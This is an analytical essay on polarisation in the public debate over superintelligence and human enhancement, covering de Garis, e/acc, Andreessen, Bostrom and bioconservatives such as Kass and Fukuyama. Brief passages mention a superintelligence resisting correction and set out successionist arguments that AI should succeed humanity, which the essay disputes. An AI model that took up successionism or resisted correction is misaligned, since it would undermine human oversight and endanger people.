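# Transhumanists, accelerationists and their opponents: polarisation in the public debate about superintelligence

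## The two camps and what polarisation means

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. For decades it interested mainly philosophers, futurists and science-fiction writers. One of its old speculations was a machine far more intelligent than any human, and progress in artificial intelligence has now made that a concern for companies, voters and legislatures. The argument over whether to build such a machine overlaps with an older one over whether to alter human beings, and people often describe the two as a single fight between those who want to go beyond human limits and those who want to stop the technology.

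In this two-camp picture, accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible under few legal limits. They include the effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc. (The word "accelerationist" also has political meanings unrelated to this dispute.) Their humanist opponents would stop superintelligence or radical enhancement to keep human beings, and human control, as they are. Others often call these opponents "anti-technology", but only a few of them oppose technology itself. Some are bioconservatives, who oppose some or all human enhancement on grounds of dignity, nature, equality or religion. The picture has no obvious place for cautious transhumanists, who share transhumanist hopes but want superintelligence delayed until someone can make it safe. The hostile names "doomer" and "decel", used for people who warn of AI catastrophe or want AI slowed, cover both cautious transhumanists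 and bioconservatives, though the two groups want very different futures.

### The ideas and where they came from

In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, the British biologist Julian Huxley wanted a name for the belief that the human species could transcend itself as a whole. He described it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". His methods were mild by later standards: better education, more beautiful towns, techniques of spiritual development and a policy to check population growth. The essay does not mention thinking machines. *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, a short web history, traces the modern sense of the word to Max More and colleagues at the Extropy Institute, a futurist organisation of the 1990s.

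Human enhancement is the use of medicine, genetics or devices to raise human capacities above the healthy norm. A drug that restores a failing memory is treatment, but it counts as enhancement if a healthy person takes it to remember more than healthy people normally can. The preface to the book series that includes Dunér's *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* lists genetic engineering, information technology, regenerative medicine, robotics and nanotechnology among the tools of enhancement.

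In the public debate, superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Some writers use the word more broadly. A reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also allows for a biological superintelligence, which scientists might produce by genetic engineering. Under this broader definition, AI and human enhancement are both ways to create superintelligence, so a person who objects to superintelligence itself will object to both.

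The statistician I. J. Good made the central argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities would also design better machines than humans. Those machines would design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before 2000.

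The technological singularity is a predicted point after which self-improving machines would make change too fast for people to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had used the word in print since January 1983, by his own account in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quoted Good's argument and added three more routes to superhuman intelligence: computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed the physical extinction of the human race among its possible results. Even so, he thought prohibition was hopeless, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it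 first.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known optimist on the subject, uses the word differently. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) defines the singularity as a merger in which nanotechnology connects human brains to virtual neurons in the cloud and multiplies their computing power millions of times. Kurzweil expects it around 2045. He bases the forecast on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that each advance in information technology makes the next stage easier to design, so computing grows exponentially cheaper. For Vinge, the singularity ends the human era, whereas Kurzweil thinks people will improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt. Two people who both expect the singularity may therefore disagree about whether humanity will survive it.

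### De Garis's forecast of a political split

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains, predicted that politics would divide over superintelligent machines, which he called "artilects", short for artificial intellects. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he argued that one question was likely to dominate global politics in the twenty-first century: who or what is to be the dominant species on the planet? He called for a world conference on the question.

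The forecast began with two camps. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) named them Cosmists, who would let artilects evolve freely, and Terras, who would forbid them, and compared the pair with capitalists and communists. He considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to run the experiment there, but noted that the artilects might come back. A third group, the Cyborgs, wants to become artilects by adding components to human brains. In a draft of *The Artilect War*, a book published in 2005, de Garis (2001) left open whether the Cyborgs were a separate category or a subgroup of the Cosmists. His 2008 conference paper, also titled *The Artilect War*, gives three major camps in the abstract and "two (arguably three)" in the text.

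The 2008 paper presents each group's case. Cosmists see human concerns as puny beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and regard building artilects as the next step of evolution and a kind of religion for scientists. They also expect to win by default, because industry will profit from ever smarter machines and neither the American nor the Chinese military can let the other get ahead. Terrans, as de Garis now called the Terras, answer that engineers will have to evolve such complex machines instead of designing them, so nobody will be able to predict their behaviour, and that the only way to keep the risk of extermination at zero is never to build them. Cyborgs reply that if everyone became an artilect, there would be nothing left to fight about. Terrans would reject this because they see advanced Cyborgs and artilects as the same threat.

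De Garis predicted that household robots would become smarter each year and make their owners uneasy. Political parties would form around the three positions, and assassinations and sabotage would follow. The Terrans would then strike first, knowing that they had to act before the machines outgrew them. He expected the war to come late in the century and kill billions. But in the 2001 draft he wrote that the artilect war would not happen if machines went from the first signs of intelligence to runaway growth in less than about five years, because the human quarrel would not have time to escalate.

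De Garis had very little evidence for any of this. He extrapolated the death toll from the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars. His only evidence for the split was the votes he took at the end of his talks, when he asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. The votes split roughly 50/50, sometimes 60/40 either way, and he inferred that such an even division would make the conflict more bitter. Yet he also reported that most people, himself included, were highly ambivalent. A forced yes-or-no vote would split about evenly whether the audience was ambivalent or made up of two equal groups of fanatics, so the results don't show which it was.

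### Four meanings of polarisation

Political scientists met the same difficulty in ordinary politics and use several distinct terms to deal with it. In *Mass Polarization*, Lelkes (2016) asks what people mean when they call the public polarised.

Issue polarisation means that opinions on a question gather at two extremes. Sorting means that opinions line up with party or group membership, whether or not they are extreme. Either can occur without the other, as two imaginary countries show. Each has two parties of fifty people, whose opinions are placed on a scale from 0 ("stop AI") to 10 ("accelerate it"). In the first country, every member of one party stands at 4 and every member of the other at 6. In the second, each party has 25 members at 0 and 25 at 10. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely the opinions spread.

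| | Parties at 4 and 6 | Each party half at 0, half at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean opinion | 5 | 5 |
| Variance | 1 | 25 |
| Gap between the party averages | 2 | 0 |
| Share of the variance that party explains | 100% | 0% |
| Result of a yes/no vote on accelerating | 50/50 | 50/50 |

In the first country everyone is one point from the mean, so the variance is 1. Opinion is completely sorted by party, meaning that anyone who knows a person's party knows that person's opinion, but the parties are close enough that they could easily compromise. In the second country everyone is five points from the mean, so the variance is 25, the largest this scale allows, yet knowing someone's party doesn't help predict their opinion. A newspaper that reported only the average, or only a vote of the kind de Garis took, would describe the two countries identically.

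Variance can be higher in a population with no camps than in one with two. If 99 people are spread evenly along the scale, nine at each of the eleven points, the variance is 10. If half of a population is at 2 and half at 8, the variance is only 9. For this reason *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, distinguishes dispersion (how far opinions spread) from bimodality (whether they form two humps). *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) compared political attitudes in 155 countries and found a rank correlation of −0.31 between spread and bimodality across the 137 countries where it could compare the two. Alignment, its counterpart to sorting, had almost no relation to either spread (+0.08) or bimodality (+0.02) across 96 countries. A researcher who measures only one of the three therefore learns little about the other two.

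Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other side, however close their opinions are. The table records positions on a scale, not feelings, so the 4s and the 6s might loathe one another without the table showing it. Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, argues that something like this happened in the United States, where partisan bias and anger grew as party and political identities became more closely aligned, but disagreement about issues did not grow as much.

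Finally, elites, meaning politicians, company founders, prominent authors and lobbyists, may be far apart in their views even when the public is not. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) reports wide agreement among scholars that American party elites have moved apart since the 1970s, and that sorting and affective polarisation have both risen among ordinary voters. But one study it cites, which used 67 survey questions asked between 1956 and 2012, found no increase in the variance of voters' opinions. *Do Polarization Narratives Apply to Politics on the Periphery?*, a study of Atlantic Canada, also treats division among elites as much better established than division of the public into two camps, and adds that only a minority of people hold views consistently at one end of the spectrum.

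These findings concern politics in general and cannot be applied to AI without fresh evidence. They do give a reason to distrust conclusions about public opinion drawn from a furious exchange between two technology investors on social media, which is evidence about elites. The dispute may still spread to the public later. *The evolving study of political polarization* describes an account of sorting in which voters take cues from leaders and bring their opinions into line with their party without becoming more extreme.

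### Why the quality of the argument might matter

Some researchers regard poor debate about AI as a danger in itself. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) set out ways in which AI could lead to human extinction, and they include "discourse impairment" among the hazardous social conditions. They mean that people and institutions fail to assess the risk together because they cannot discuss it properly. They describe four ways this could happen. Too many false alarms could teach the public to ignore warnings. Researchers could stop sharing what they know for fear of spreading dangerous information. The topic could remind people so strongly of science fiction that they refuse to take it seriously. Or it could become politicised, with arguments about the risk closely tied to particular ideologies.

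They use climate change as their model of politicisation, since beliefs about it correlate strongly with party affiliation. They cite work suggesting that climate scientists may understate their own risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI became politicised in the same way, governments would decide on worse information, and individuals would lose the chance to correct their judgement by talking to people who disagree. The danger they describe is sorting, as defined above. The country with parties at 4 and 6 is fully sorted despite its mild opinions, while the country divided between 0 and 10 is not sorted, although compromise there would be far harder.

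Critch and Krueger described something that "could someday" happen with AI, by analogy with climate. They proposed no technical remedy, but they suggested monitoring whether AI researchers feel able to state their views honestly and whether public and expert opinion on the risks agree.

Several years later, the debate can be studied directly and not only by analogy. Do the camps disagree about what superintelligence would do, or about the value of staying human? Does talk of acceleration drive them further apart? Do voters and parties divide along the same line as the founders and authors who do most of the public arguing? How has the dispute affected policy on altering human beings and on AI?

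## The case for acceleration and for going beyond human limits

Most people agree that a doctor who restores a patient's failing memory has done something good. Transhumanists argue that a treatment that improves a healthy person's memory by as much is good too, because that person also benefits and the normal level is only a fact about how good people's memories happen to be now. Ageing makes the line between restoring and enhancing memory even harder to defend, because some forgetfulness is normal at eighty. If medicine could only restore people to the norm for their age, doctors could treat dementia but not the ordinary memory decline of old age.

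One objection to human enhancement is that some advantages work only by comparison. The bioethicist Søren Holm asked what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. This is right about status and probably about height, but a better memory, like the ability to read, is useful even when everyone has it. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) quote Holm's remark and note that it looks odd given the near-universal approval of education, which also aims to make people think better. They suspected that much of the opposition to enhancement came from a bias in favour of whatever already exists.

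### The reversal test

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey that offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had reliable service, and another had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the second group's. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the first group's.

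To detect the same bias in ethics, Bostrom and Ord imagine a safe and affordable treatment that would raise average intelligence a little. Someone might object that the consequences would be bad overall, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. But hardly anyone thinks it would be good to lower average intelligence a little. An objector who agrees must believe that the present average is a local optimum, a point from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a curve are local optima, so the objector should give some reason for thinking that the present average is one.

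Sometimes there is a good reason to leave a trait as it is. Evolution has probably tuned the ratio of heart size to body size, and few people would want to change it. Bostrom and Ord do not think this reasoning applies to intelligence, which evolved when food was scarce, large brains were hard to feed and large-headed babies were dangerous to bear. They consider three other objections to raising intelligence. The first is that change is disruptive, since school curricula, for example, would have to be rewritten, but the disruption is temporary and the benefit lasts. The second is that change carries unknown risks, but it may also bring unknown gains. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen music or poetry. The third comes from philosophers who hold that nobody has a duty to create better-off people who would not otherwise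 exist. Even they would agree that it is foolish for an existing person to eat lead paint, which lowers intelligence, and this suggests that a little more intelligence would be good for that person.

A second version of the test addresses these replies in a single scenario. A poison enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a new gene therapy permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the loss, so people take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were before the accident unless they act. Should they add more poison to the water to prevent this? Anyone who says no prefers the higher level even after allowing for evolution, transition costs and risk. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for the therapy even if there was never any poison.

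Bostrom and Ord also discuss a real case from *Beyond Therapy*, in which the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but added that it would not wish for shorter ones. They reply that the council should have given an argument for the present lifespan. But they think the philosopher Michael Sandel's view may pass their test, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now.

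Other philosophers have disputed how much the test proves. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that a preference for existing things of value can be fully rational, so the bias is not always an error. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, holds that objectors can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. According to *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, people who cannot state a reason for leaving things alone may still be following a useful instinct. That is possible, but this reasoning would protect bad customs as well as good ones. Nebel's objection is harder to dismiss, though it supports protecting a particular person or institution more than it supports protecting a population average.

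The size of the change matters more to the present debate. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the present average is 100, that the best average is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 200, and that society is worse off the further it is from the best. A change of 5 points would then do harm in both directions only if the best average lies between 97.5 and 102.5, which has a probability of 1 in 30. For a change of 50 points, it would have to lie between 75 and 125, which has a probability of 1 in 3. Opposing radical enhancement therefore doesn't require the remarkable coincidence that opposing modest enhancement does.

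The test also does not settle how fast companies should develop AI. It challenges only people who think that both a faster and a slower pace would be worse, and neither accelerationists nor those who want a halt think that.

### Posthuman dignity

Some bioconservatives object that enhancement would damage human dignity. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answers by separating two senses of the word. Dignity can mean moral status, the right of every person to a basic level of respect. It can also mean excellence or nobility, which some people have more of than others. Bostrom argues that posthumans, who might stay healthy indefinitely and have minds far beyond any current human's, could have dignity in both senses.

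The political theorist Francis Fukuyama had warned that if people stopped believing that humans have a special status, the weakest might lose their protection. Bostrom replies that societies can extend respect to more people without taking it from others, as Western societies did when they granted full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people. Critics who fear that enhancement would undermine human excellence often point to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but no one in that novel is enhanced, and its rulers deliberately stunt most people. Bostrom therefore sees the danger in governments that decide what people should be, as in the coercive eugenics programmes of the twentieth century. He would let adults decide for themselves and, normally, let parents decide for their children.

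Bostrom also rejects nature as a guide to what is right. The bioethicist Leon Kass had urged respect for the "special gift" of human nature. Bostrom answers that nature also gave people cancer, dementia and a capacity for genocide, and that people are right to refuse such gifts.

Bostrom's reply to the fear of violence is weaker. Three health lawyers, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, had predicted that posthumans and ordinary humans might try to kill or enslave one another. Bostrom points out that the tallest 90% of the population could already gang up on the shortest 10%, and that laws and institutions prevent it. But tall people are only slightly stronger than short people and depend on them in many ways. The history of expanding moral status is limited as a precedent for the same reason, since the newly included groups were as able as those who admitted them. When one species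 has been far more capable than another, as humans are than cattle, the weaker one has not done well.

Bostrom defends a broad freedom to enhance people, but in the same essay he makes an exception for beings powerful enough to take over the planet. He argues that their maker would have to ensure that they had humane inclinations, and that the programmer of a supposedly friendly superintelligence should have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than the alternative.

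### Up-wing politics and the proactionary principle

Other transhumanists wanted a political programme. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary (1930–2000) changed his name to FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. His *Up-Wingers: A Futurist Manifesto* (1973) dismisses both left and right as "down" because both accept the basic human predicament and only try to improve life within it. Up-wingers "accept no human predicament as permanent" and see death and scarcity as problems for technology to solve.

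In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a hostile account of this tradition, Thomas objects that it tries to escape politics by imagining a world without limits. The objection has some merit, because if scientists find a cure for ageing, somebody still has to decide who gets it first and who pays. FM-2030 could reply that generations of politicians had argued about how to divide a short life and had done little to lengthen it.

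The same impatience led Max More, of the Extropy Institute, to propose a rule for regulators. He opposed the precautionary principle, which says that a threat of serious harm can justify protective measures before science has established that the harm is real. More thought that regulators who followed it considered the harm a new technology might do but overlooked the harm people would suffer without it. For example, the victims of a bad drug can be identified and can take legal action, but when a regulator delays a good drug, patients die of their disease and nobody connects their deaths with the delay.

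More's alternative, the proactionary principle, starts from the claim that freedom to innovate is highly valuable to humanity, and it sets conditions for anyone who would restrict that freedom. They should judge risks by the available science instead of popular fear. They should also consider the restriction's drawbacks, including lost opportunities, and keep it in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm it is meant to prevent. These conditions are sensible, but they do not always favour speed. Someone who, unlike More, puts the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 10% could apply them exactly as written and conclude that a very severe restriction was proportionate.

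In *The Proactionary Imperative*, the sociologist Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska argued that the contest between proactionary and precautionary would replace the one between left and right. Fuller expected free-market libertarians and socialists who believe in technology to join on the "up" side, and religious traditionalists to join the greens on the "down" side. Some transhumanist history fits the first of these alliances. Thomas counts the socialist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, the libertarian More and the social democrat James Hughes among transhumanism's forerunners and adherents. But these people remained left or right, so the new division seems so far to have been added to the old one rather than to have replaced it. Thomas also sees today's technology billionaires as forming an alliance with Donald Trump's movement, which would put part of the "up" side firmly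 on the right.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism began in 2022 as an online movement whose name played on "effective altruism". That May, four pseudonymous authors published an early newsletter about it. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

Its doctrine starts with the physicist Jeremy England's theory of the origin of life, which builds on a result in statistical physics. In a system exchanging heat with surroundings at temperature T, the probability of a sequence of microscopic events divided by the probability of its exact reverse is e^(Q/kT), where Q is the heat released into the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. A sequence that releases 10kT of heat is therefore about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Because changes that release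 a lot of heat are hard to undo, England proposed that matter exposed to a steady source of energy, such as sunlight, may drift into arrangements that absorb and dissipate energy well, as living things do.

Verdon and his allies extend the idea from cells to civilisations. In their view, a growing, intelligent civilisation is even better at finding and using up energy, and the universe has a bias towards such futures, which they describe as following the "will of the universe". They measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they command. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, each step multiplies power ten billion times, and a Type I civilisation uses about 10^16 watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts and would need about 500 times as much to reach Type I. E/acc supporters regard artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any intellectual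 task a person can, as the way to move up the scale, and conclude that people should build it as fast as possible.

The physics does not support that "should", because England's theory, if correct, describes what matter tends to do, not what people ought to do. Bostrom and Ord had already made the same point about evolution, which selects for reproduction and sometimes favours cruelty. Bostrom's answer to Kass applies too. Accelerationists who defend human enhancement by denying that short lives are good because they are natural must also deny that dissipating energy is good because it is natural. Forest fires also dissipate energy, as would machines that had killed everybody and covered the Earth in power stations.

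E/acc supporters can repair the argument in two ways. They can say that conscious life is good and that more energy allows more of it. This is a respectable moral view, but it rests on the value of conscious life, and physics is relevant only to how to get more of it. Or they can say that societies that grow will outcompete those that refuse to. That would give people who want to survive a reason to grow, provided this kind of growth doesn't kill them.

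The political part of the doctrine does not depend on the physics. Many e/acc supporters are libertarians, and they trust markets for the reason the economist Friedrich Hayek gave: prices combine knowledge that is scattered among millions of people and that no planner could collect. They argue that if many companies offer competing AIs, customers can abandon the ones that serve them badly, and no single system can dominate the rest. They see central regulation as the greater danger. In their view, a licensing regime would leave the most powerful technology in history to a government and the few large firms able to meet its conditions, and any mistake by the regulator would affect everyone.

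The most persuasive part of e/acc is its fear of central control. Any authority that could prevent everybody on Earth from building a superintelligence would itself be very powerful, and people who want a ban have to explain who would keep it in check. But an unregulated race may not keep power dispersed either. If I. J. Good was right that intelligent machines would design better ones, the first company to build such a machine could be far ahead of its rivals within months, and customers would have no alternative. Markets also correct mistakes only after somebody has suffered from them, so they couldn't correct a mistake that killed everyone.

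### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The investor Marc Andreessen published the best-known statement of these ideas, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. It is about 5,200 words long, much of it in short sentences beginning "We believe". Its "patron saints" include Beff Jezos and Nick Land, the philosopher most closely associated with the older kind of accelerationism.

Most of Andreessen's manifesto is an argument about economic growth. He names population, natural resources and technology as its three sources, and argues that growth has to come from technology because population growth is slowing and resources are limited. He denies that the owners of technology take most of the gains, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. He also argues that smarter machines would help people produce cheaper energy, which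 would power more machines, until most goods cost very little. The statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 claims in the manifesto and agreed with 84% of them, but he would not extend its accelerationism to the existential risk from AI.

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventable deaths caused by holding it back are "a form of murder". The first claim is More's argument about the delayed drug, and it must be true in many cases. If an AI system would have found a cure in 2030 and a moratorium moves the discovery to 2035, the people who die of the disease in those five years die because of the moratorium. Honest opponents should admit this, as do cautious transhumanists, who have calculated the harm done by delay. But Andreessen leaves out the deaths that delay might prevent, which should be counted too. The charge of murder goes further still,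 since by the same reasoning a government that built a road when it could have paid for medical research would also be guilty of murder.

Andreessen argues from history that the risk is small. He says people invented the Green Revolution in response to starvation, electric light in response to darkness, and vaccines in response to pandemics. This record is impressive, and many alarms about new technology have also come to nothing. Bostrom recalls that commentators in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage for children conceived by in vitro fertilisation, and were entirely wrong.

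It is unclear how far this carries over to superintelligence. Engineers made electricity safe by learning from many fires and electrocutions, but a superintelligence that went wrong might resist correction and might leave no chance for a second attempt. The historical record is also biased, because any species able to look back on its inventions has survived them, however dangerous they were. And one of Andreessen's own examples, vaccines, does not support freedom from regulation, since vaccines normally reach the public only after regulators have examined trial results.

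### Enhanced humans, useful machines or successors

The people in this section all dislike restrictions, but they want at least three different things. Some want to improve human beings. Others want to use AI to make everyone rich and healthy. A few are willing to see machines replace humanity, a view often called successionism. Bostrom's essay *Transhumanist Values* lists the enhancement of human capacities and the creation of superintelligent machines as separate themes, and a person can want either without the other.

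FM-2030 and More wanted to enhance humans, and some technology executives now share that goal. In *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, Olson (2026) reports that Elon Musk plans to increase production of brain implants at his company Neuralink, partly so that people can keep pace with superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence programme, wants to put off having children until such devices can augment the children's intelligence.

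Andreessen wants AI to be a tool. In his manifesto he insists that the machines work for people, and in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* he described AI as mathematics and code that people own and control. If that description is correct, AI cannot become humanity's successor, but people worried about superintelligence doubt that it is.

Verdon goes further in a 2022 statement of e/acc principles, in which he and another of the pseudonymous founders express no special loyalty to biological life and expect intelligence to move to other materials to spread to the stars. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that the handover to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. De Garis's Cosmists held much the same view.

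Successionists can borrow their best argument from Bostrom, who held that dignity depends on what a being is and can become, not on its ancestry, and wanted moral recognition for all who need it, "flesh or silicon". They can argue that if machines could think, feel and love better than people do, it should not matter that they were not born, just as parents hope that their children will surpass them. But parents do not expect their children to kill them, and a worthy successor would not make it acceptable to get rid of the people already here. There is also no guarantee that the successor would be worthy. A machine could be far better than humans at obtaining energy and feel nothing, yet it would rank just as highly under the thermodynamic argument.

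The three goals also conflict with one another. A child born with enhanced intelligence takes twenty years to grow up, so very fast progress in AI could make the enhancement pointless before it had any effect. People who want AI to be a tool need to keep control of it, but successionists are prepared to give up that control. Supporters of the three goals can overlook these conflicts as long as the only question is whether to regulate.

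Musk has at various times sounded like a supporter of all three. In August 2014 he tweeted the hope that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, a line that opens Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Musk plainly feared that humans would play this role, and he added that this was unfortunately becoming more and more probable, according to the Spanish version of the tweet in Alvy's *Superinteligencias futuras* (2015).

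In October 2026 Musk returned to the phrase, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented his new remark as a reversal. According to the report, he now said that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he was still concerned about safety. The remark is ambiguous. The headline makes it sound like successionism, but people could send machines into space and still be alive and in charge on Earth.

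Reporters also disagreed about what Musk said in a *Tablet* magazine podcast released on 1 December. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), summarised him as saying that humans might be only the boot program for a super-AI, but that he was still on "team human". He also recalled that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist" for worrying about what AI would do to people, and said that their quarrel had led him to help found OpenAI. The news site Phoenix (凤凰网), in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), reported that he refused to reduce humans to a boot program. He argued on engineering grounds that civilisation should keep humans as a safety net, because they have a long record of surviving on Earth and nobody has yet shown that digital superintelligence is reliable. Computers similarly keep their boot loaders because they need them again after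 a crash.

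## The case for keeping human beings as they are

Musk's argument for keeping humans as a safety net would fail once engineers showed that superintelligent machines were reliable. His humanist opponents don't make the case for humans depend on their usefulness. They think a human life has worth whether or not it is useful to anything more intelligent, and that some improvements would destroy more than they added. They agree on little else and differ widely over which machines and treatments to forbid.

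### Repugnance and the cloned child

In 1997 a team led by Ian Wilmut announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult ewe's cell. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, argued that nobody should clone a human being. He began from the fact that most people found the idea revolting and few could explain why. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. But he held that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. His example was incest between father and daughter. Someone who objected to it only because of the genetic risks of inbreeding would miss most of what is wrong with it. Kass therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss a widespread horror as timidity or superstition, whereas Bostrom and Ord later put it on the defenders of the status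 quo.

Critics called this the "yuck factor". BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* reports their complaint that disgust evolved to protect people from things like spiders, and that public policy should rest on reason. A stronger objection is that many people once felt the same certain disgust at interracial marriage, and Kass has no test for telling a crucial case from a prejudice. If the test is whether somebody can find good reasons afterwards, the argument rests on those reasons rather than on the disgust.

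Kass did offer reasons, and they are better than his reputation suggests. One was that cloning was unsafe. Wilmut's team transferred 277 nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one lamb, so a first attempt with humans would be an unethical experiment on the child. This objection would weaken if cloning became reliable in animals. Another reason concerned identity. Defenders of cloning point out that a clone of Mel Gibson would not be Mel Gibson, and Kass asked why they then also insist that nobody be cloned without consent. If genes had nothing to do with who a person is, he argued, Gibson would have no grounds for complaint. The argument is clever but not decisive, because people can object to the unauthorised use of their photograph without believing that the photograph makes them who they are.

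Kass objected to cloning mainly because he saw a difference between begetting a child and making one. Parents who conceive in the ordinary way accept whatever child arrives, while parents who choose a whole genome stand above the child as a maker stands above a product. Kass called this despotism even when the parents are kind. Anticipating the reversal test, a friend asked him whether he would have to defend cloning as natural if people had always reproduced asexually and someone invented sex. Kass replied that asexual creatures could never have become human, because love and social life grew out of the search for a mate. He may be right about how the species arose, but it doesn't follow that each person must be conceived through sex, and children conceived by IVF seem to love their families as other children do.

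Kass, who trained as a doctor and a biochemist, was not against technology. He did not object in principle to gene therapy that heals, even in an embryo, and he thought that treating eggs or sperm was less radical than cloning. He wanted an international ban on human cloning, or at least a national one. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, he also endorsed HR 1644, a bill in Congress, because he believed that once laboratories produced cloned embryos "the eugenic revolution will have begun".

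Leon Kass feared a comfortable future. In The New Republic (2001), he described the citizens of Aldous Huxley's Brave New World as healthy and amused people who no longer read, think, love or govern themselves, and who are too dehumanised to notice the loss. If that could happen, people's satisfaction with a technology would be poor evidence that it had done them good. But the same premise lets a critic dismiss any amount of satisfaction, so the critic also needs an independent account of what people have lost.

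Opposition to cloning did not begin as a conservative cause. According to the Washington Examiner's *Liberalism and Cloning*, the liberal constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe opposed it in the 1970s, as did James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA.

### Human nature, authorship and gifts

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama argued that political equality depends on a belief that everyone shares something beneath differences of race, sex, class and talent. He called it Factor X, the quality that remains when a person's accidental characteristics are stripped away and that entitles them to a minimum of respect. He thought it consisted of reason, language, moral choice and emotion combined in a whole person, not any one of them alone, and that it rested on the genes typical of the species. If rights depend on a shared nature and that nature depends on genes, redesigning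 the genes puts those rights at risk. In a 2004 article he added that good and bad traits are entangled, so people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either.

Fukuyama's Factor X is too vague to serve as the basis for human rights. If nobody can say which combination of qualities makes it up, there is no way to tell when an alteration has removed it, and human beings already vary a great deal without losing their rights. His worry about inheritance is harder to answer. If only rich families could buy better genes, their children would start with a biological advantage as well as a social one, and would pass both on to the next generation. Subsidies might prevent that, though governments have not managed to equalise schooling, which is simpler. Fukuyama wanted a ban on reproductive cloning, and regulators with the power to permit treatment and restrict enhancement, much as governments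 already regulate drugs.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the case without appealing to a human essence. He started from two assumptions that most liberals share: people should be able to see themselves as the authors of their own lives, and they should meet one another as equals. A teenager whose parents pushed her to play the piano can argue with them and give it up, but she cannot reverse a choice they made about her genes. They made that choice alone, and she can never be in the same position toward them.

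One reply to Habermas is that nobody writes their own genome, whether it comes from chance or from a designer. Habermas can answer that only the designed child has to live with somebody else's plan. How much this matters depends on the plan. A body built for basketball limits a child's choices, but a better memory is useful in almost any life, and parents already make irreversible choices of that kind when they decide which language a baby will hear first. Habermas accepted genetic changes that prevent grave illness, because parents can presume that the child would agree to them. His argument does not apply to an adult who chooses a memory drug or a brain implant.

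In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel objected to the drive for mastery itself. He thought autonomy was the wrong basis for an objection, because no child chooses its genes anyway. He argued that parents who design their children lose an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrowed from the theologian William F. May. He saw the same fault in parents who use no biotechnology but manage every hour of a child's day.

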